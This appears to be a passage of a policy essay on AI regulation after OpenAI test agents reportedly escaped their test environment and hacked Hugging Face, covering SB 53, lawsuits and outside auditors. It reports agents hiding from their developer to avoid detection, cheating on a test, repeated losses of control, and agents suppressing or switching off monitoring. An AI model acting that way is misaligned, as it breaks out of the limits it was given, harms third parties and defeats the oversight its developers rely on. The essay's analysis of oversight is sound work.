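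The main public documents appear when a company releases a model. At least one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so it had no system card. The attack on Hugging Face came out of internal testing, which public disclosures cover least, but officials have sometimes blurred this point. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model that then attacked Hugging Face.

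If a company named a danger in its framework but didn't prevent it, a regulator should ask for records of what the company did. If the framework never mentioned the danger, those records may show perfect compliance, so it is more useful to change what frameworks have to cover. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage the risks of using their own models, and a state that wanted frameworks to cover containment could build on that requirement.

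### Why SB 53's reporting duty reportedly didn't apply

The state said that SB 53 did not require companies to report an AI system breaking into another company, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute defines the reporting duty more narrowly than Quiroz-Gutierrez, who describes it as covering a loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". That description would seem to include two weeks of repair work.

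| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or injury results | No, since there were no known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, since that takes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| A loss of control causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but without known injuries |
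| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The last row is the hardest to judge. US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the agents worried about getting caught and coordinated to avoid detection (Blumenthal, 2026). That looks like deceiving the developer. The exception for tests doesn't obviously apply, because the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. KQED reported that the models "were told to hack" but not to leave their environment or break into another company.

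The answer then depends on whether the deception showed "materially" greater catastrophic risk. One can argue that it did, because hundreds of agents hid from their developer while attacking a real company, which is an alarming sign that something worse could happen. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did modest damage, so one could also argue that this was a long way from 50 deaths. I think a careful lawyer could defend either reading, and the company decides first because it files the report.

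The law's computing threshold may be another gap. By the estimates CSIS cites, GPT-4.5 was the only OpenAI model above it in May 2026. If the models that attacked Hugging Face were below the threshold, the incident wouldn't have been reportable, whatever they did.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho's paper that the governor should have gone with the original draft. Wiener is defending his own bill, but Singer and Phillips-Robins, who support SB 53, had also worried about its narrowed incident rules. New York's shorter deadline won't help with an incident that falls outside the definition.

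### Who told the public, and how long it took

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face also announced the intrusion in the week before OpenAI did, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. At that point, Hugging Face suspected an AI agent. OpenAI told the public on 21 July that the agents were its own.

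OpenAI's disclosure was fairly quick. SB 53 would have given the company 15 days to file a report that only the state would have seen. The narrow definition therefore probably deprived California of little information about the Hugging Face attack. The victim was well known and had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long.

The definition matters much more for incidents without such a victim. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. These figures call for caution because Radar Digital is a minor outlet and nobody has published a definition of "lost control", which might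 cover anything from a serious attack to an agent that briefly opened a web page it shouldn't have. Still, if nobody was hurt, a regulator who relied on SB 53's incident reports might not have learned of any of these incidents.

OpenAI may also have known about related activity well before July. Blumenthal describes nearly 20,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on an abandoned German website over several weeks. The researchers who found the messages suggested that OpenAI had learned of the activity by June and cut off access. If they are right, at least ten weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery and Blumenthal's letter of 9 September, and outsiders were the ones who revealed the activity. The letter also cites a report in Time that an OpenAI employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal raised these points as questions to OpenAI,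 not as findings.

Anthropic reported its four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, starting nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Press reports about Meta's and Google's models followed in August and September. This order doesn't show whether OpenAI's disclosure led the other companies to check their logs more closely or only made it riskier for them to stay silent. None of the four companies went public before Hugging Face did.

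### Investigations in the states, Washington and Brussels

Alabama acted early. On 24 August, its attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the company's safeguards in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 gives the state no power to demand a company's records, so Bonta had to use investigative powers from other laws. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena.

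The state describes the inquiry as thwarted, but the inquiry did produce the figure of 80, the most important fact in the case. The state couldn't have learned that figure from the frameworks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is taking a similar approach. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices because it has no AI safety statute to enforce here. What the companies told their customers is therefore likely to matter a great deal.

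By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission has much stronger powers than California, but it may not be able to use them here, because some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. That argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 in June. If the lawyers are right about both models, Europe's rules don't cover such testing, and neither do the companies' frameworks.

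### What California's complaint pleads

Bonta filed the suit on 16 November against OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company. The caption cites two laws, neither written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Civil Code lets the state act against a "public nuisance", which here means interfering with people's safe use of their property, including computers.

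Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, sets out how the claims fit together:

- OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they created a public nuisance.
- They were fraudulent because OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, and because its agents got into other people's systems by deception.
- They were unfair because OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

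SB 53 is in neither the caption nor that list, so the case appears to rest on general law. The penalties also suggest this. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

The smaller figure could still produce a large total, depending on what the court counts as a violation. For illustration, the two defendants would together owe $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control were a violation, or $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took against Hugging Face were one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, but the court order probably matters more to the state than the money. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging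 Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works, whereas SB 53's penalty clause offers only fines.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Pusateri also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

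The objection that OpenAI was singled out has some merit against the nuisance and unfairness claims, where a court might well ask what other careful developers do. It is no defense to the deception claim, because if OpenAI told the public that it constantly watched its models and it didn't, the statement was misleading regardless of how many rivals had the same problem. The nonprofits' suit also weakens the objection somewhat, because it uses the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

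These are all still allegations. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", the usual legal wording for things a party believes but may not yet be able to prove.

### Using a framework to prove deception

The Preparedness Framework appears in the case as evidence. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI failed to implement the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework called for. Arntz adds that OpenAI allegedly didn't monitor models' reasoning live in the relevant training and test environments. Bonta therefore accuses OpenAI of departing from its framework, but doesn't appear to charge that departure as an offence under SB 53.

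That might be attractive because an SB 53 case could be hard to prove. The state would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was binding, even though OpenAI has had a separate legal framework since May. Then it would have to show that the monitoring clause applied to these models, in this test environment, in July. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI has already argued at length about when a safeguard is required.

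In a deception case, the state has to show, roughly, that what OpenAI told the public was likely to mislead people about how it tested its models. It can use statements from voluntary documents and blog posts as well as legally required ones, and it can consider them together. A sentence about monitoring in a framework, an assurance elsewhere about secure test environments and a cheerful interview might each be defensible alone but together give the public a false picture. Keeping the strongest promises out of the legally required framework protects a company from fines for breaking them, but not from a deception claim.

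SB 53 has its own ban on misleading statements, but Bonta didn't use it. He didn't explain why in the complaint, but he may have expected OpenAI to argue that an attack of this size had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, or to invoke the law's good-faith exception. The Unfair Competition Law is stricter, because the state generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

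OpenAI still has decent arguments. A framework is partly a plan, and a company that fails to carry out a plan hasn't necessarily lied. Some of the safeguards in the Preparedness Framework are examples of what OpenAI might do, so the exact wording about monitoring will matter a lot. OpenAI can also point to its own warnings. The February system card said that monitoring of one model happened after the fact, and a court may think that anyone who read the documents together would not have expected someone to be watching every agent live. But the state says the people OpenAI misled include ordinary customers, who don't read system cards.

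Deception claims change what companies can safely write. Precise promises are the main risk under SB 53, but under a deception claim the risk comes from reassuring statements, whether or not they are precise. A company can protect itself by stating the limits of its safeguards alongside the safeguards. "We monitor our models, but not live during training" would be hard to call misleading, and a regulator who read it in June would also have known where to look.

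However, a company's candour can also be used against it. Boone notes that Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and its November research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Regulators should want these disclosures most, so it would be a bad result if OpenAI's rivals concluded that they should stop looking for such problems. A court could make that less likely by going easier on failures that a company finds and publishes itself than on those that come out through a victim or a subpoena.

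## What audits and outside assessors can confirm

California needed a subpoena to learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and by then the agents had already broken into Hugging Face. An outside assessor working inside the company might have learned this months earlier. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to admit such assessors, and several governments wanted to make outside checks compulsory. The conclusions a regulator can draw from a check depend on what the assessor set out to do.

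### Three jobs that people call an audit

An outside assessor can check that a company followed its safety framework, repeat the company's tests, or judge whether the framework is adequate.

| Job | Access needed | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the company followed its framework | Dated records of tests and decisions, every version of the framework, logs from internal systems, staff who can explain gaps | The company did what it promised | Whether the promises were worth much |
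| Repeating the tests | The model, including unreleased versions and versions without safeguards, plus the test materials and computing power | The company reported its results accurately | Whether these were the right tests |
| Judging whether the framework is adequate | The company's full argument about risk, unredacted, and the evidence and people behind it | A qualified outsider found the reasoning sound | Whether the outsider is right |

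If a framework promises an uplift trial before each major release, an assessor can check compliance using the trial's records and the version of the framework in force at the time, with little knowledge of biology. Repeating the trial requires the same model, the same instructions and a laboratory. Even if the company ran the trial as promised and reported it accurately, an assessor judging its adequacy would still have to ask whether a trial on novices is the right test, since the likelier attacker might be a trained team.

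A compliance check is useful only if the assessor chooses which decisions to examine. Suppose a company made 200 decisions under its framework in a year and broke its own rules in 10 of them. If an assessor draws 20 decisions at random from a complete list, the sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one breach. Drawing 50 raises that to about 95%. If the company chooses the 20, or leaves problematic decisions off the list, a clean result may be no evidence of compliance.

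The timing of an assessor's access to the model matters a lot for repeated tests. Outsiders have often received only the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, for three reasons. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo tests models for a living, so it gains from wider access. But it is right that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

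### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside assessors ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools.

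METR limited its first big assessment to how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

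Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

Those terms are better than the ones METR worked under before. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review. Anthropic didn't block or redact it. But a company's power to veto reviews weakens every review it allows, because readers can't tell whether it blocked a harsher one.

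Besides METR, Anthropic's assessors include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose business if a popular model were found unsafe. Anthropic itself says assessors shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

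### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The programme that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November is much more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes it as a voluntary step but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

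| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and later its monitoring |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety |

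The four assignments cover useful subjects, but none includes checking whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework or its Frontier Governance Framework. Even if all four went perfectly, they would not resolve The Midas Project's complaints about missing safeguards and risk tiers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI.

The assessors' access to staff is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company would know about the meeting before the employee could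 report a problem. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records it can see don't settle the matter and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so a regulator would at least know what to ask about.

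Transluce has published the most detailed terms for an outside assessment of OpenAI. Its staff get six weeks, from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests and training records. They can ask for more, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI turns down. The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so this restriction could apply if a similar attack happened again. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an investigator with subpoena power could demand them.

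*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed. It makes less sense for a broken promise, because a company that released a model without a promised test can't undo that by running the test later.

### The auditors promised to the White House

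Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have also made promises about auditors to the US government. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", in Anthropic's words. Reuters reported on 3 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that the six had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline for setting minimum standards for the companies' internal controls is a month later, on 31 January 2027.

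The phrase "auditors or evaluators" also covers very different kinds of work. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If they do, a company can keep the Accord's pledge without letting anyone check whether it follows its own framework.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve Transluce's individual staff | The company |
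| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic provides equipment, workspace and use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI provides computing and workspace | Not settled by the pledge or the deadlines |
| What the company can hold back | It can require redactions but can't veto a report | It can ask for redactions and delays; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models | Not settled by the pledge or the deadlines |
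| What reaches a regulator | The published report | The published reports | Not settled by the pledge or the deadlines |

### What assessors have found so far

OpenAI's pilots have only just started, so most of the published findings come from METR's work on Anthropic. These findings show that an outsider with access can catch things that a careful reader of public documents can't.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model carried very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff about how they used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had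 seen only Anthropic's report. A regulator who heard only that an outside assessor "agreed with Anthropic" would not know that the company's own evidence was inadequate.

The November findings matter more because they concern a threshold that Anthropic was close to crossing. METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research. That threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress.

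In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by the head of a consultancy, compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out Anthropic's doubt, which a regulator most needed to know about. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that the review prompted the decision.

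Eleven weeks of access didn't produce a firm estimate of how much progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimate as around twice the earlier rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The benchmark measurement behind that estimate was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmark gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An assessor can't determine whether a company has more than doubled its rate of progress when the answer depends on which of these calculations counts.

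Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster, a fair concern about evidence on speeding up AI research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so an official with legal powers would know roughly what to request.

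METR also assessed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how it monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public report could include non-public facts only with the companies' approval. Companies may be franker on those terms, but the public report can't reveal a weakness that a company wants to keep private.

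### Can METR be independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision therefore overstates METR's independence, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

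Gyges is right about authority. The case against METR's independence is weaker, since METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic and told readers when it couldn't show them the evidence. But a friendly assessor that softens no findings can still do damage by not thinking to look somewhere. METR also came up with the idea of safety frameworks, so it may not be the best judge of whether they work. A regulator would learn more from a second assessor with a different background than from a longer report by the same one.

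Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes another safeguard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Assessors would publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can judge the assessors as well as the companies. A company would then find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient assessor. Anthropic's redactions show how far publication can fall short of this when the evidence is commercially valuable.

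### Checks that the law will require

Illinois is the only state that requires outside audits. Its annual audits, which start in 2028, are compliance checks, and the state gets only the redacted report. Illinois would learn that an auditor had found a breach, but might have to investigate for itself to see the evidence.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two new California laws on outside assessors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Registration could answer some of Gyges's objections, since the state could refuse to list an auditor with close ties to a company it audits. Neither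 law appears to require companies to use these assessors, since the governor's office presents mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal.

A November 2026 report from California's Government Operations Agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers, instead of leaving companies to set their own, and that outsiders test and verify models throughout training, development and release. It also recommends broader incident reporting and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. If the legislature passed these measures, California would have most of what SB 53 lacks. Governor Newsom, who vetoed mandatory audits in 2024, leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

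Ziosi and colleagues, the Carnegie researchers who support SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, give more modest advice on implementing the law. They want California to decide early which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials will sort urgent incident reports from the rest, because these choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also want more capacity for outside assessment, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research.

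Their point about detail matters most for audits, since an auditor can't check a promise that a company never wrote down. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so officials can encourage fuller frameworks more easily than they can require them. (One of the Carnegie writers works at Transluce, which would benefit from a larger role for assessors.)

### A clean audit of a weak framework

Gallagher supports independent audits but argues that they solve little if the standards are too easy to meet, as with Anthropic's compliance framework. A clean audit could even make matters worse, because customers, insurers and legislators might take "independently audited" to mean "safe" when the auditor had confirmed only that the company kept easy promises.

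The objection is strong against compliance checks but much weaker against the other two jobs. METR didn't need a demanding framework to discover that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, or that the company's private estimate was less certain than its public one. Even a compliance auditor has to see the test records, and may notice that a public statement about them is false. California can penalise such a statement however little the framework requires. But an auditor who finds a dangerous practice that the framework allows may have no duty to report it. A law could easily fix that by requiring auditors to report serious risks they find, whether or not the company has broken a rule.

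### Who should write the standards

A better remedy might be to have someone other than the companies write the rules. Gallagher points to accounting, where the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for American companies under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator. Companies apply those rules, and outside auditors check the result.

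The dispute over the pace of Anthropic's research is a good test of this idea. A standards body could decide which models to count, over what period, and how much uncertainty is enough to trigger action. Those rules wouldn't settle whether the true figure is 1.4 or 1.9, but every company would have to report the same measure, and none could choose the calculation that kept it below the threshold.

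The idea works less well for loss of control. Accountants broadly agree on what cash and debts are, but there are no settled methods, Cotra notes, for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove, so Cotra thinks the urgent task is to produce much more evidence before any audits. If a board wrote a loss-of-control test today, it might require every company to run a bad test. It could still set rules for what records companies keep, how they report failed tests, and who must approve a release.

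Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a different arrangement. In Gallagher's summary, the government would define the outcomes it wants, then license and oversee competing private bodies that would work out the technical methods for achieving them. California has moved some way towards this with the verification organisations in SB 813. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on the November report.

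Competition should push these private regulators to find better and cheaper tests. It could also push them to be lenient, if companies can choose their own regulator. The government is meant to catch leniency by monitoring outcomes, but the most important outcomes are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's companies have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's companies have a 1 in 100 chance. After five years, the lenient regulator would still have a 95% chance of having had no catastrophes, and officials could hardly tell the two apart. They would have to judge the regulators by more frequent events, such as models escaping test environments or failing later tests after a regulator had cleared them. That requires the wider incident reporting that California's November report recommends.

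Either remedy would require money and staff. Anthropic expects to spend $1 billion over five years on its partnership with Accenture, which is $200 million a year, or about 1% of the annual revenue that Gallagher cites for the company. The largest developers can afford that, but a start-up probably couldn't, which matters because California's report proposes baseline standards for every developer. The state could scale the checks to the danger and ask a small company for little more than proof that its models are far below the thresholds for concern.

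More funding would not quickly produce more expert assessors, and demand for them is about to jump. One organization, METR, is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Accord gives six companies until the end of December to hire auditors. People with ordinary audit training could ease the shortage a little by doing much of the compliance work on records and approvals, leaving specialists more time to assess the models.

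Giving outside assessors access also creates more targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to its account for public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Assessors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and machines, as METR does at Anthropic. But the company then controls the tools they use to examine it, so they need a way to report publicly when it refuses a request.

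Detailed rules can also become outdated quickly, which is why Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements arguably a strength. Gallagher largely accepts this as a reason to keep legislators away from technical detail, but not to leave that detail to the companies. An expert body could replace an outdated test within months if the law let it. Under SB 53, even changing the definition of a "frontier" model requires a vote of the legislature.
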